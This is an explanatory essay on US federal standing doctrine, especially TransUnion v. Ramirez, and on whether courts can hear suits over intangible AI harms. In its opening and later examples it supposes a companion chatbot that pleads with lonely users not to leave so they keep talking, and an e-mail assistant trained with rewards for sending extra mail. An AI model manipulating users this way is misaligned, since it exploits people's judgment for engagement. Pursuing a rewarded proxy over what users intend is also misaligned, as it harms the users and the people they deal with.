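# Whether US courts can hear claims about AI harms that have no traditional counterpart

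## What a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear a claim

Standing is the right to have a court hear one's claim. To have standing in a US federal court, the plaintiff (the person who brings the suit) must show that the defendant's conduct hurt them in a way that federal judges recognise. A judge who finds no such injury dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. Judges derive this requirement from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". Broken bones and lost money clearly satisfy it. An intangible injury counts only if it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally accepted as a reason to sue, a test that took its present form in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

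Some of the harms people expect from artificial intelligence have no obvious traditional counterpart. Manipulation is influence on a person's choices that bypasses or exploits their judgment instead of informing it. For example, a companion chatbot might answer every "goodnight" with a plea not to leave, because pleading keeps lonely users talking. Epistemic degradation is a decline in people's ability, individually or collectively, to tell what is true. If a town's residents look up rumours about school closures and keep finding fluent, invented articles, they might after a few months stop believing the school's genuine notices too. Diffuse misalignment harm comes from AI systems that pursue something other than what users or society intend, and it is spread so thinly that no one person's share is large or easy to trace. For example, an e-mail assistant meant to save time might have been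 trained with rewards for sending messages, so that everyone who deals with its users loses a minute or two a day to extra mail.

Congress could outlaw all three and let the people affected sue, but a federal court might still be unable to hear their claims. That depends on three Supreme Court cases that did not involve AI, one about endangered species abroad and two about errors in consumer data.

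### Injury, cause and remedy

The standard list of what a plaintiff must show comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires each federal agency to consult the Secretary of the Interior or the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that projects the agency funds are not likely to jeopardise endangered species. A conservation group sued to extend that duty to projects abroad. The group relied on two members who had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where two such projects were under way. Both hoped to return to see endangered animals, but neither had travel plans. Although the Act allowed "any person" to sue over a violation, the Court held that the group lacked standing.

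According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the Constitution requires a plaintiff to show at least three things. First, the plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact. This means harm to something the law protects, and the harm must be concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either real already or imminent, not conjectural. Second, the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and not result from the independent action of a third party who is not before the court. Third, it must be likely, not merely speculative, that a decision in the plaintiff's favour would redress the injury. The plaintiff bears the burden of showing all three, with allegations at the start of the case and evidence at trial.

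The two travellers failed to show an "imminent" injury because they only hoped to return some day and could not say when they would be harmed. The "any person" clause did not give them standing either. Every citizen has the same interest in seeing the government obey its own statutes, and federal courts refuse to hear an individual's complaint based on that shared interest, which they call a generalized grievance.

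A suit can fail for lack of a causal link even when the injury is clear. Suppose a prankster used a chatbot to write the false articles about the school and then posted them. A resident who sued the chatbot's developer would have to show that confusion about a school is an injury and explain why the prankster's own choice did not break the causal link.

### A legal claim without standing

Standing is different from a cause of action, the legal rule that entitles people to a remedy once they prove certain facts. When a statute lets injured people sue, and not only officials, it creates a private right of action. A café owner who loses customers to a new rival has a financial injury, but she has no cause of action because no law forbids ordinary competition.

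People may be unable to sue in federal court over a new kind of harm even when a statute gives them the right to sue. In *TransUnion*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, described a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land in breach of a federal environmental law. In his example, Congress has let people anywhere in the country sue over the breach and collect statutory damages, a sum that the statute fixes for each violation and that is payable without proof of the size of the loss. The neighbour can sue in federal court, but a resident of Hawaii whom the pollution never touched cannot, because "an injury in law is not an injury in fact."

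The distinction is less clear than the example suggests. Beske, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, accepts that the two ideas are not identical but notes that many have argued they should be. Injury is also an essential element of a cause of action, so a judge who finds no concrete injury has in effect already addressed part of the claim itself.

### Concrete and particular

Thomas Robins discovered that Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people from many databases, described him as a married father in his fifties who was employed, fairly affluent and had a graduate degree. According to his complaint, all of this was wrong. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 statute that requires consumer reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. An agency that willfully violates the Act owes the consumer either actual damages or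 statutory damages of $100 to $1,000. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the suit proceed. It reasoned that Spokeo had violated Robins's own statutory rights, not just other people's, and that his interest in the handling of his credit information was individual rather than collective.

In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–2 that the Ninth Circuit's analysis was incomplete. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Ninth Circuit's two observations showed only that the injury was particular, meaning that it affected Robins in a personal and individual way. They did not show that it was concrete, meaning that it was real and actually existed. An error can easily be particular without being concrete. Alito gave the example of a wrong zip code. It concerns one identifiable person, but it is hard to imagine how passing it on could, by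 itself, cause that person any concrete harm.

An injury that many people share can still be particular to each of them, so large numbers alone do not make it a generalized grievance. A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's slip opinion gives the example of a mass tort, a single wrong that injures a great many people, in which each victim suffers their own injury. This leaves some room for suits over AI products with millions of users, provided each plaintiff can point to something that happened to them.

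A concrete injury also does not have to be tangible. The Court had long heard cases about lost freedom of speech or religion. Alito named history and the judgment of Congress as guides for deciding which other intangible harms qualify. Because the case-or-controversy requirement rests on historical practice, it helps to ask whether the harm has a "close relationship" to one that English or American courts have traditionally treated as grounds for a lawsuit. Congress is also well placed to identify intangible harms. But a plaintiff does not automatically satisfy Article III whenever a statute grants a right and authorises a suit over it, and a bare procedural violation without concrete harm is not enough.

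The Court did not decide whether Robins himself had standing and sent the case back. According to Wikipedia's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins*, the Ninth Circuit again found in 2017 that he did, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in 2018. *Spokeo* required judges to consider both history and Congress's judgment, but it did not settle what they should do when Congress had plainly authorised a suit and the harm had no close historical match.

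### 8,185 false alarms

That conflict came to a head over a product called OFAC Name Screen Alert. The Office of Foreign Assets Control, part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom Americans generally may not do business. From 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold its customers a check against the list. Its software compared only first and last names. An earlier victim, Sandra Cortez, had won a jury verdict against the company over an alert that matched her to a woman born 27 years after her. TransUnion responded by requiring an exact match of names and by changing "match" to "potential match", but it still did not compare birth dates.

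In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law and agreed on a price for a car. The dealer's credit check came back with an alert, and a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy that did not mention the alert, then a separate letter saying that his name was a potential match. The letter did not come with the summary of consumer rights that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

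Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter in the first seven months of 2011, a class of 8,185 people. He claimed that the company had violated the Act by failing to follow reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate, failing to disclose complete files on request, and leaving out the summary of rights. Before trial, both sides agreed that during those months TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on only 1,853 class members, including Ramirez, and not on the other 6,332. This fact later decided most of the case. The jury found for the whole class on all three claims. It set statutory damages at $984.22 per person and punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, at $6,353.08 per person, so the whole award came to more than $60 million. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, which brought the total to about $40 million,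 and upheld the rest.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It readily found that the 1,853 people had standing, because their harm resembled that of defamation, an old wrong. Defamation means publishing to a third party a statement that exposes someone to hatred, contempt or ridicule, and TransUnion had told car dealers and lenders that these people might be terrorists or drug traffickers. The company objected that defamation requires a literally false statement and that "potential match" was at most misleading. Kavanaugh answered that the harm of being labelled a potential terrorist is close enough to that of being labelled a terrorist.

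The claims of the 6,332 failed on the same comparison. Defamation requires publication because the law protected a person's reputation, not their feelings about an insult, and a file that nobody outside the company sees does not damage anyone's reputation. Kavanaugh compared such a file to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had "published" the alerts to its own employees and to the vendors who printed its letters. The Court held that they had raised this argument too late and that it failed anyway, because defamation generally requires evidence that someone read the document and did not merely process it. The plaintiffs also argued that TransUnion had probably sent out reports on many of the 6,332 at some point in the 46 months for which they sought damages, because people seldom ask for their credit file unless they are about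 to borrow. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but found the inference too weak. The plaintiffs' lawyers could have tried to trace such people and prove that their reports had been sent, but they had not.

Only Ramirez kept his standing on the two claims about the mailings. There was no evidence that any other class member had even opened the envelopes, or that the missing information had confused them or stopped them from correcting an error. The federal government, which took part in the case as a non-party, suggested that the defective mailings were themselves an "informational injury". The majority disagreed because the plaintiffs had complained of receiving information in the wrong format, not of failing to receive it, and had identified no harm that followed. Anyone suing over a degraded supply of information would have to address this reasoning.

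The award of about $40 million therefore could not stand. The Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which could consider whether the suit should continue as a class action. At the per-person amount the Ninth Circuit had approved, the 1,853 class members with standing would receive about $9.1 million in total, but that amount had covered three claims, and everyone except Ramirez now had only one. The four dissenters, led by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought Congress's decision to let these consumers sue should have been enough to give them standing. The ruling applies only to suits in federal court, because Article III does not bind state courts.

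### How close the resemblance must be

Under the majority's resemblance test, a plaintiff must identify "a close historical or common-law analogue" for the injury. The common law is the law judges built up case by case, and an analogue is an older wrong, such as defamation or fraud, to which a judge can compare the new harm. The U.S. Supreme Court did not demand "an exact duplicate", but it also denied that *Spokeo* was an "open-ended invitation" to loosen Article III to suit contemporary beliefs about which suits belong in federal court. The opinion shows how close the resemblance must be more through examples than through a rule. The Court found a misleading label similar enough to a false one, but did not find an unpublished file similar enough to a published one. Damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs)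 all count, as do some harms that the Constitution specifies, such as the abridgment of free speech.

Congress has a role in deciding what counts as a concrete harm, though a smaller one than the plaintiffs wanted. It may "elevate" a harm that already exists but that the law did not previously redress, and judges must give that decision due respect. But it may not "simply enact an injury into existence", a phrase Kavanaugh borrowed from Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit. Suppose Congress declared by statute that a chatbot injures its users when it pleads with them to stay, and set damages at $500 per plea. A federal judge would have to give weight to that declaration, but would still have to decide independently whether the user in the case had suffered a concrete harm.

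Federal courts use the test daily. *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On* (Caldwell and Batalden, 2026) counted more than 5,000 federal court citations of the TransUnion decision as of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* had suggested that the decision might become a model for disputes over privacy rights and other statutory violations. The Supreme Court still relies on it, citing it in *Bost v. Illinois State Bd. of Elections*, from the term that began in October 2025, for the point that damage to reputation is a classic Article III injury.

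Federal courts still accept intangible injuries, particularly when the Constitution protects the right at issue. In April 2026 the Supreme Court held that a religious nonprofit had standing to challenge a state subpoena for its donors' personal information. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the present injury was to the group's First Amendment freedom of association. A user manipulated by a private company's chatbot cannot rely on the First Amendment in the same way, because it restricts only governments.

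### Harm that has not happened yet

The 6,332 also argued that even if no lender had seen their alerts, TransUnion might have sent them out at any moment. They relied on *Spokeo*, where the U.S. Supreme Court had said that a risk of real harm can sometimes be concrete. The Court replied that a plaintiff must show standing separately for each form of relief. Someone who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may seek an injunction, a court order that makes the defendant stop, because its purpose is to prevent the harm. Damages compensate for past harm, so a plaintiff can sue for them if the risk has turned into harm by the time of trial, but otherwise there is nothing to compensate.

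Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver who is swerving across the lanes. She can sue him if he hits her car, but if she gets home safely, she cannot collect damages for having been in danger. On this reasoning, someone an AI system has put in danger might obtain a court order to prevent the harm while the danger lasts, but would get no money for the exposure alone.

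The majority added that the risk in this case was too speculative in any event, because the plaintiffs had not shown that lenders were likely to request their files. The Court left open whether distress from knowing about a risk could support a claim for damages, perhaps by analogy to the traditional tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The 6,332 plaintiffs could not make that argument, because they had not shown that they even knew the alerts were in their files.

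## The case for keeping federal courts to traditional kinds of harm

Defenders of the resemblance test are mainly concerned with who should enforce the law when a breach has hurt nobody in particular, and they can hold this view without thinking that intangible harms are trivial. *TransUnion and Concrete Harm* (Pincus, Parasharami and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version of their case. Its four writers are lawyers at Mayer Brown, a large firm that represents businesses, and it was published by the Institute for Legal Reform, which belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Companies that face class actions benefit from the test, but the Supreme Court also accepts a good part of the argument for it.

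### Who enforces the law for the public

In *TransUnion*, Kavanaugh gave a further reason to require a concrete injury, which is that Article II of the Constitution lets the executive branch choose how to enforce the law. The President, who heads that branch, must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed," and officials may warn one company, prosecute another and decide that a third breach is too small to pursue. Kavanaugh wrote that officials who answer to voters should make these choices, and that private plaintiffs "are not accountable to the people." The Court warned that without the requirement, Congress could let almost anyone sue almost any defendant for statutory damages over a violation of almost any federal law.

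Pincus and colleagues argue that a plaintiff with no injury has no harm of her own to remedy, so her suit can only serve the general interest in making the defendant obey the law. They add that a government lawyer has a duty to do justice and not simply to win, while a private plaintiff seeking a bounty has no such duty. Under the imagined statute that fixes damages at $500 for each time a chatbot pleads with a user to stay, an official might ignore a single mild plea and pursue the company whose chatbot keeps teenagers up until three in the morning. A lawyer whose fee grows with the number of pleas has no reason to make that distinction.

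This argument is strongest against plaintiffs like the Hawaii resident in Kavanaugh's example, who sues over pollution in Maine. It is weaker when a person sues another private party over something that party did to him. A consumer who sues a credit agency over his own file is enforcing his own right, and nobody thinks a landlord who does the same by suing for unpaid rent is usurping the President's powers. *TransUnion, Article III, and Expanding the Judicial Role* (2022), a Federalist Society article by a lawyer at the firm Normand PLLC, makes this distinction. It accepts that courts should stay out of the executive's province but leaves Congress to define private rights.

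The executive-power argument also doesn't help a judge decide who is unharmed. Claims by the 1,853 people whose reports reached potential creditors interfered with official discretion just as much as claims by the other 6,332, because the President did not choose to bring either group's claims.

The Court also has not always treated private enforcement for profit as an invasion of the President's powers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of any money recovered, even if the fraud cost that person nothing. The Court allowed these *qui tam* suits because Congress had assigned the plaintiffs part of the government's own claim, and because such suits had a long history in England and the American colonies. Pincus and colleagues cite the decision as proof that history governs standing, but it is also an example of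 profit-seeking private enforcement that the Constitution permits.

Article II gives the President a duty to enforce federal law, but no duty to enforce a state's wiretap statute. Federal courts also hear many state-law claims, typically when the parties come from different states, and judges still require a concrete injury in those cases. The justification for requiring one there has to come from the limits on judges themselves.

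### History as a check on judges

The drafters of the Constitution considered giving federal courts much broader authority. The Virginia Plan, an early proposal, would have let them hear "questions which may involve the national peace and harmony", and Alexander Hamilton would have gone further. The final text covers only "Cases" and "Controversies". Pincus and colleagues infer that the drafters meant the kinds of disputes English courts already handled, and argue that those courts required real damage. In 1611, for example, the Court of Common Pleas said that a master could not sue a stranger for beating his servant unless the master had lost the servant's work.

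This history is appealing because it gives a judge something to consult besides her own reactions. Sensible people disagree about whether an hour of pleading from a chatbot is a real injury or an annoyance that an adult can end by closing the app. A federal judge, who is unelected and serves for life, has no special insight into the matter. If she decides by instinct, standing will depend on which judge gets the case. If she has to compare the complaint with a traditional harm, she must at least name that harm and explain how the two are alike.

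Judge Rakoff (2025) used this method for the Ninth Circuit in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*. Ashley Popa had visited a pet-supplies website that used Microsoft software to record how visitors moved around it. According to Mayer Brown (2026), she alleged that the software had tracked her mouse movements and clicks, the products she viewed and part of her mailing address. The court held that there was "no free-roaming privacy right at common law". In *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, Dempsey expected others to quote that line widely. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits Privacy Litigation Web Tracking Tools* reports that the court compared the software to a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. The court upheld the dismissal of Popa's suit.

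But a judge less comfortable with the software might have compared it to a stranger, rather than a clerk, who follows one shopper from shelf to shelf and writes down everything she touches. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, calls the test "a subjective standard" that lets judges, rather than the elected branches, decide which interests federal law can protect.

Pincus and colleagues also need some flexibility. They accept privacy claims that they trace through an article Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published in 1890, a century after the Constitution. A landowner could traditionally sue a stranger who crossed his field and damaged nothing, which they explain by treating the stranger's presence on the land as a real-world harm in itself. By that reasoning, a persistent chatbot's presence in someone's evening might also be a real-world harm. So history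 usefully narrows a judge's options, but she still has to decide how broadly to describe the traditional wrong.

### Five thousand dollars a chat

The defenders' most practical argument is about multiplying fixed damages across a large class. California's wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, dates from 1967, when the concern was telephone taps. It sets damages of $5,000 per violation, even if the plaintiff suffered no actual damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an official analysis of a bill to amend the Act. Plaintiffs have used the Act against ordinary retailers whose websites have a chat window.

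Michael Licea, a consumer privacy advocate, sued the clothing chain American Eagle, alleging that its chat window saved customers' messages and passed them to another company. He sought to represent everyone in California whose chat messages American Eagle had recorded, stored or shared without prior express consent. *Dangerous Digital Standing* (2025), a student note in a Vanderbilt law journal, points out that many of these people would not have known about the recording or typed anything sensitive. A federal judge in California nevertheless held that Licea had standing, because the California Invasion of Privacy Act, under which he sued, protects privacy. The judge then dismissed the claim because American Eagle was a party to the conversations, but allowed Licea to amend it.

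Suppose 20,000 Californians each used a shop's chat window once. If each can claim $5,000, the shop faces a $100 million claim, even if none of them lost any money. If its lawyers put the plaintiffs' chance of winning at 3 percent, the expected loss is $3 million, before the cost of a defence. Settling for $1 million would therefore make financial sense, even though the shop would almost certainly win in court.

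A strict standing rule limits this multiplication, because each class member must show a concrete injury to recover damages. Pincus and colleagues argue that it also makes class actions harder to bring, since a judge has less reason to try thousands of claims together when each depends on what happened to a particular person.

There is good evidence that some lawyers exploit the Act. Most of the recent suits rely on a provision that California added in 2015 to govern pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials but not what anyone says. Plaintiffs argue that software does the same thing when it passes on a website visitor's internet address. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored the bill, says that suits under the Act rose from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later. It also says that a one-lawyer firm targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies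 around Sacramento on behalf of a single plaintiff, a lawyer who had never been a customer. These figures come from a lobbying group, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which thought the original bill far too broad, also called the pen-register provision "a poster child for abusive lawsuits."

The same Act has helped people with more serious complaints. Flo, an app that tracks women's reproductive health, promised to keep users' information private. A jury found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded users' confidential communications through software in the app. Plaintiffs like these have a fair chance of passing the resemblance test, since the Supreme Court lists disclosure of private information among the traditional harms. The test therefore separates the Flo users from the professional plaintiff in Sacramento reasonably well in these examples.

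After *Popa*, federal judges in California dismissed pen-register claims against Politico (Inside Privacy, *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim*) and similar claims against USA Today (Inside Class Actions, *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing*, 2026). Goldman predicted in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit* that most or all cases about software like Microsoft's would fail in the Ninth Circuit. But a plaintiff who lacks standing can usually file again in state court, where Article III does not apply, so requiring a traditional kind of harm may not get rid of weak suits.

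Moving pen-register claims to state court has often helped the defendants, for reasons unrelated to injury. The Assembly committee found that most federal judges in California thought the provision could cover website trackers, while state trial judges had mostly dismissed the claims, several because they read the law as covering only telephones. Some state judges have since begun to follow the federal rulings.

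Pincus and colleagues offer defendants an argument against such a move. They argue that if the injury requirement protects the President's power as well as limiting federal judges, it should also prevent state courts from hearing claims by unharmed plaintiffs. The argument would apply only to claims under federal statutes, so it would not help a company facing a claim under the California Act.

The California legislature eventually dealt with the pen-register suits. On September 30, 2026, the governor signed SB 690, which ends private pen-register claims over websites and apps and reaches back two years, as WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains. Only the state's attorney general can now bring these claims. A legislature can therefore withdraw an overly generous remedy without relying on the Constitution.

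Legislative change may take a while, though. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) reports that a much broader bill passed the state Senate 35–0 in June 2025, stalled in the Assembly and emerged a year later covering one provision. The wiretapping section, on which many chat-window suits rely, is unchanged. Both sides had money at stake. Ortiz's *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law* (2026) reports that the backers included Meta, Amazon, Google and X as well as small firms, while Sidley's *Consumer Class Actions Update* (2026) attributes the narrower version to lobbying by plaintiffs' lawyers.

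### Private suits over AI

Goldberg and Hansen apply the same reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*. They want states to let only officials enforce any new AI statute. They wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, and both are lawyers at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies in liability suits.

Goldberg and Hansen argue that existing state law already forbids companies to advertise an AI system falsely, supply a defective one or deceive people with fake audio and video. Discrimination law applies whether a person or a program turns down a job applicant. People injured by AI can sue under those laws today. When an AI system makes a mistake, the fault may lie with the developer, the business that deployed it or the user, and an official who investigates first is better placed to sort that out than a lawyer who starts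 with a lawsuit. They predict that private suits by people who have not been injured would slow innovation, leave people with fewer AI products and push customers towards cheaper, less safe foreign systems.

Supporters of keeping federal courts to traditional kinds of harm mainly cite an Illinois law on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data, which sets damages of $1,000 per violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that a plaintiff need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion over the fingerprint scans of 9,500 employees.

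Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found that plaintiffs received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. The first figure is for one person and the second is for a legal team. In a class of 50,000, payments of $506 would total more than $25 million. Goldberg and Hansen don't count the products that companies kept out of Illinois because of the law, so the claim that suits would deter useful AI remains a prediction, although $17 billion would make most companies cautious.

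The claim that existing law is enough is stronger for fraud than for the harms at issue here. A companion chatbot can plead with a lonely user all night without saying anything false. Official enforcement might not cover these harms either, because Goldberg and Hansen would allow financial penalties only where someone used AI maliciously and caused "specific, identifiable harm." The e-mail assistant that wastes a minute or two of everyone's day would meet neither condition, because nobody intended the extra mail and no one person's loss is large enough to identify.

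Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to new technology statutes in general, arguing that new inventions provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that big technology companies have the most influence over what the legislation contains. Dickinson would rely on the general rules of contract, tort and criminal law, which judges can extend case by case. This supports the suspicion of novel statutory claims, but it fits poorly with Goldberg and Hansen's faith in officials, because Dickinson lists biased government enforcement among the drawbacks of legislating early. Someone who distrusts both new statutes and the officials who enforce them has to rely largely on private suits under old torts, and judges can adapt those torts to AI only in cases they agree to hear.

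## The case that the rule stops legislatures from answering new harms

Critics of *TransUnion* want legislatures to have more say over which new harms people can sue for, but they don't share a theory of standing. Justice Clarence Thomas thinks that someone who sues over a violation of her own rights need not prove that it hurt her. Justice Elena Kagan would still require a real harm but would usually accept Congress's view of what counts as one. Several law professors criticize the Court's account of legal history, or its refusal to allow damages for a risk of harm. People suing under an AI statute might therefore have standing under one of these views but not under another.

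### One foot on the field

Thomas's dissent, which Kagan and Justices Stephen Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor joined, separates private rights from duties to the public. A private right belongs to an individual, so when the Constitution was written, a landowner could sue a stranger who set foot on her field, even if he damaged nothing. People owe other duties to the community as a whole. Schwartz's *Privacy Standing* quotes Thomas's example, the duty not to overgraze public land. A shared right to the grass was not enough for a villager to sue a neighbour who put too many sheep on the common. The villager also had to have suffered special damage himself, for instance if his only cow had starved.

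Thomas applies the same distinction to rights that a legislature creates. In 1790 the first Congress passed a copyright law that let an author collect a fixed sum for every pirated page, even if she could not show that she had lost money. Beske (2026) notes in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* that the author had to share the proceeds with the government. On Thomas's view, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gave each of the 8,185 class members a right to reasonable care over their own file. TransUnion violated that right, so all of them could sue, whether or not a lender ever saw the alert.

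The majority replied that Congress could get around this distinction by careful drafting. It could turn any regulatory duty into a private right for everyone in the country by declaring that companies owe the duty to each individual. In Kavanaugh's example of the polluting factory, Congress would only have to say that every American has a personal right to clean air in Maine.

Beske thinks judges can already identify this problem. For more than twenty years they have examined the wording and structure of statutes to decide whether Congress meant to give individuals rights of their own. But that method only shows what Congress intended, so it would not stop a Congress that openly intended to give everyone the same right. Thomas's better answer is that the violation must still be particular to the plaintiff. Because nothing has happened to the resident of Hawaii, her claim fails that test,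 whatever the statute calls her right.

The 1611 case of the beaten servant, which the defenders cite, does not clearly contradict Thomas either. The beating violated the servant's right to be left alone. The master had a right to the servant's work, so he could sue only if he lost some of it.

### A lawsuit for a token sum

A few months before *TransUnion*, Thomas had written an opinion for eight of the nine justices that seemed to accept much of his theory. Chike Uzuegbunam, a student at Georgia Gwinnett College, was handing out religious literature in a plaza when campus police told him that he needed a permit and could speak only in two small "free speech" zones. He got the permit and began speaking in a zone, but the police stopped him again because passers-by had complained.

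He sued, and the college dropped its policy, so he no longer needed an injunction. His remaining claim was for nominal damages, a token sum awarded to mark the violation of a right. The lower courts dismissed the case. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) the Supreme Court revived it, reasoning that English and early American judges had treated every violation of a right as damaging in itself. For example, they had awarded nominal damages against a bank that paid a cheque one day late. Without that practice, people would have had no remedy for the loss of rights that are hard to price, such as the right to vote.

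Beske points out that four justices who joined this opinion then joined the *TransUnion* majority, which went the other way without citing it. Beske concludes that the Court now treats rights created by Congress as second-class, because a plaintiff has to prove actual harm to enforce them but not to enforce rights under the Constitution or the common law. Schwartz compares the Court's method to "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

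The two decisions are easier to reconcile than these criticisms suggest. Nobody disputed that Uzuegbunam had suffered an injury. The police had silenced him, and the *TransUnion* majority counts the abridgment of free speech as a concrete harm. The justices were deciding whether a token payment could redress that injury.

The old cases behind the decision are harder for the majority to explain. A customer whose bank pays a cheque a day late, and who loses nothing, looks a lot like a consumer whose credit agency keeps a false file that no lender sees. A historical test therefore seems to favour hearing both claims. A defender of the decision could answer that the bank broke a promise to its customer, while TransUnion had promised nothing to the 6,332 consumers. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why a landowner could sue a trespasser who left only a footprint and had promised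 nothing.

### Who decides what hurts

Kagan, joined by Breyer and Sotomayor, agreed with most of Thomas's dissent but wrote separately because she does not think a violated right is enough. She thinks Article III also requires a concrete injury, though she would count a risk of harm as one, according to ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims*, she would have judges generally defer to Congress on whether an injury is concrete and overrule it only when a suit had no reasonable connection with preventing harm or compensating for it. She accused the majority of turning standing "from a doctrine of judicial modesty into a tool of judicial aggrandizement."

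The Court's own refusal to create new rights to sue supports this view. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper sought damages from a border agent, claiming the agent had violated his constitutional rights. No statute authorized the suit, and the Court rejected it, saying that Congress is better suited than judges to weigh the costs and benefits of allowing suits for damages. In the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Congress had weighed them and chosen to allow suits. Beske objects that the Court praises Congress's judgment when Congress withholds a right to sue but overrides that judgment when Congress grants one.

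Older cases also support Kagan. *What's Standing After TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (Chemerinsky, 2021) collects decisions in which the Court let people sue over injuries that existed only because of a statute. In 1972 it let two white tenants sue who said their landlord's refusal to rent to Black applicants had deprived them of life in an integrated community. In 1982 it let a Black "tester" sue who had asked about flats only to check for discrimination. The Fair Housing Act gave everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, and the owner had allegedly lied to her. The common law recognised neither her right nor the one the tenants claimed.

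Chemerinsky warns that *TransUnion*, read literally, would also stop people from enforcing the Freedom of Information Act, the right to family leave and the ban on racial discrimination in hotels. This seems too pessimistic. A worker fired for taking family leave has lost wages, and Chemerinsky accepts that financial loss is enough. Schwartz notes that the *TransUnion* majority reaffirmed the Court's decisions on access to public records and mentioned the tester cases with approval. Chemerinsky also makes a more modest and more plausible prediction that, if a statute protects something other than money or bodies, whether people can enforce it may depend on how serious a particular judge thinks the harm is.

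Defenders of the rule reply that if Congress can declare anything an injury, Article III no longer limits Congress. Chemerinsky answers that a right is different from permission to sue. In *Lujan*, the Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue but gave nobody a personal right. That answer works for *Lujan*, but Kagan's test has a gap, because any suit against a polluter helps prevent pollution, even if the plaintiff lives five thousand miles away. To exclude the resident of Hawaii, Kagan has to mean harm to the plaintiff, so she relies as much as Thomas does on the rule that an injury must be particular.

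### Small harms and recent traditions

Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron, law professors who specialise in privacy, object that the kind of harm judges recognise most easily is rare in their field. In *Privacy Harms*, they observe that one unwanted e-mail, or one broken promise not to share a phone number, does very little damage. When hundreds or thousands of companies do the same thing to millions of people, the total damage is large, but each plaintiff's complaint looks trivial. Other harms come later, and someone whose data a company has leaked may not know for years whether anyone will misuse it. Legislatures respond with statutory damages because losses like these are real but hard to measure.

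*Standing and Privacy Harms* (Solove and Citron, 2021) applies this to the false terrorist alerts. A sensible person who knows that her credit file contains such an alert will put off applying for a loan or a job until the company removes it, so she is harmed even if no lender sees the file. This explains well how an unpublished error can do damage. It would not have helped the 6,332, who had not shown that they knew about the alerts, but it would help future plaintiffs who could testify that they had put off applying.

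The same two writers call the requirement of a close resemblance a "horseshoe test", after the game in which a near miss scores points. They also question how traditional the Court's traditional harms are. The Court lists disclosure of private facts and intrusion upon seclusion, but judges recognised neither for more than a decade after Warren and Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in 1890, and the first court to consider the idea rejected it. The scholar William Prosser sorted the cases into categories in 1960, and state courts adopted them gradually. According to Schwartz, Minnesota accepted its first privacy tort in 1998. That was 28 years after the enactment of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, whose protections the Court found too novel.

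Schwartz adds that Congress passed the Act because the older torts had already failed. Defamation law had done little to restrain credit bureaus since they appeared in the nineteenth century. Congress gave the agencies partial immunity from state-law claims for defamation and invasion of privacy, and in return it gave consumers a right to sue under the Act. After *TransUnion*, the agencies keep their immunity, but many consumers can't sue under the Act in federal court. A defender of the rule can fairly say that Congress can't enlarge judges' powers under Article III by striking a bargain. Still, it is odd to test a consumer's claim by its resemblance to defamation when Congress created the claim partly as a substitute for defamation suits.

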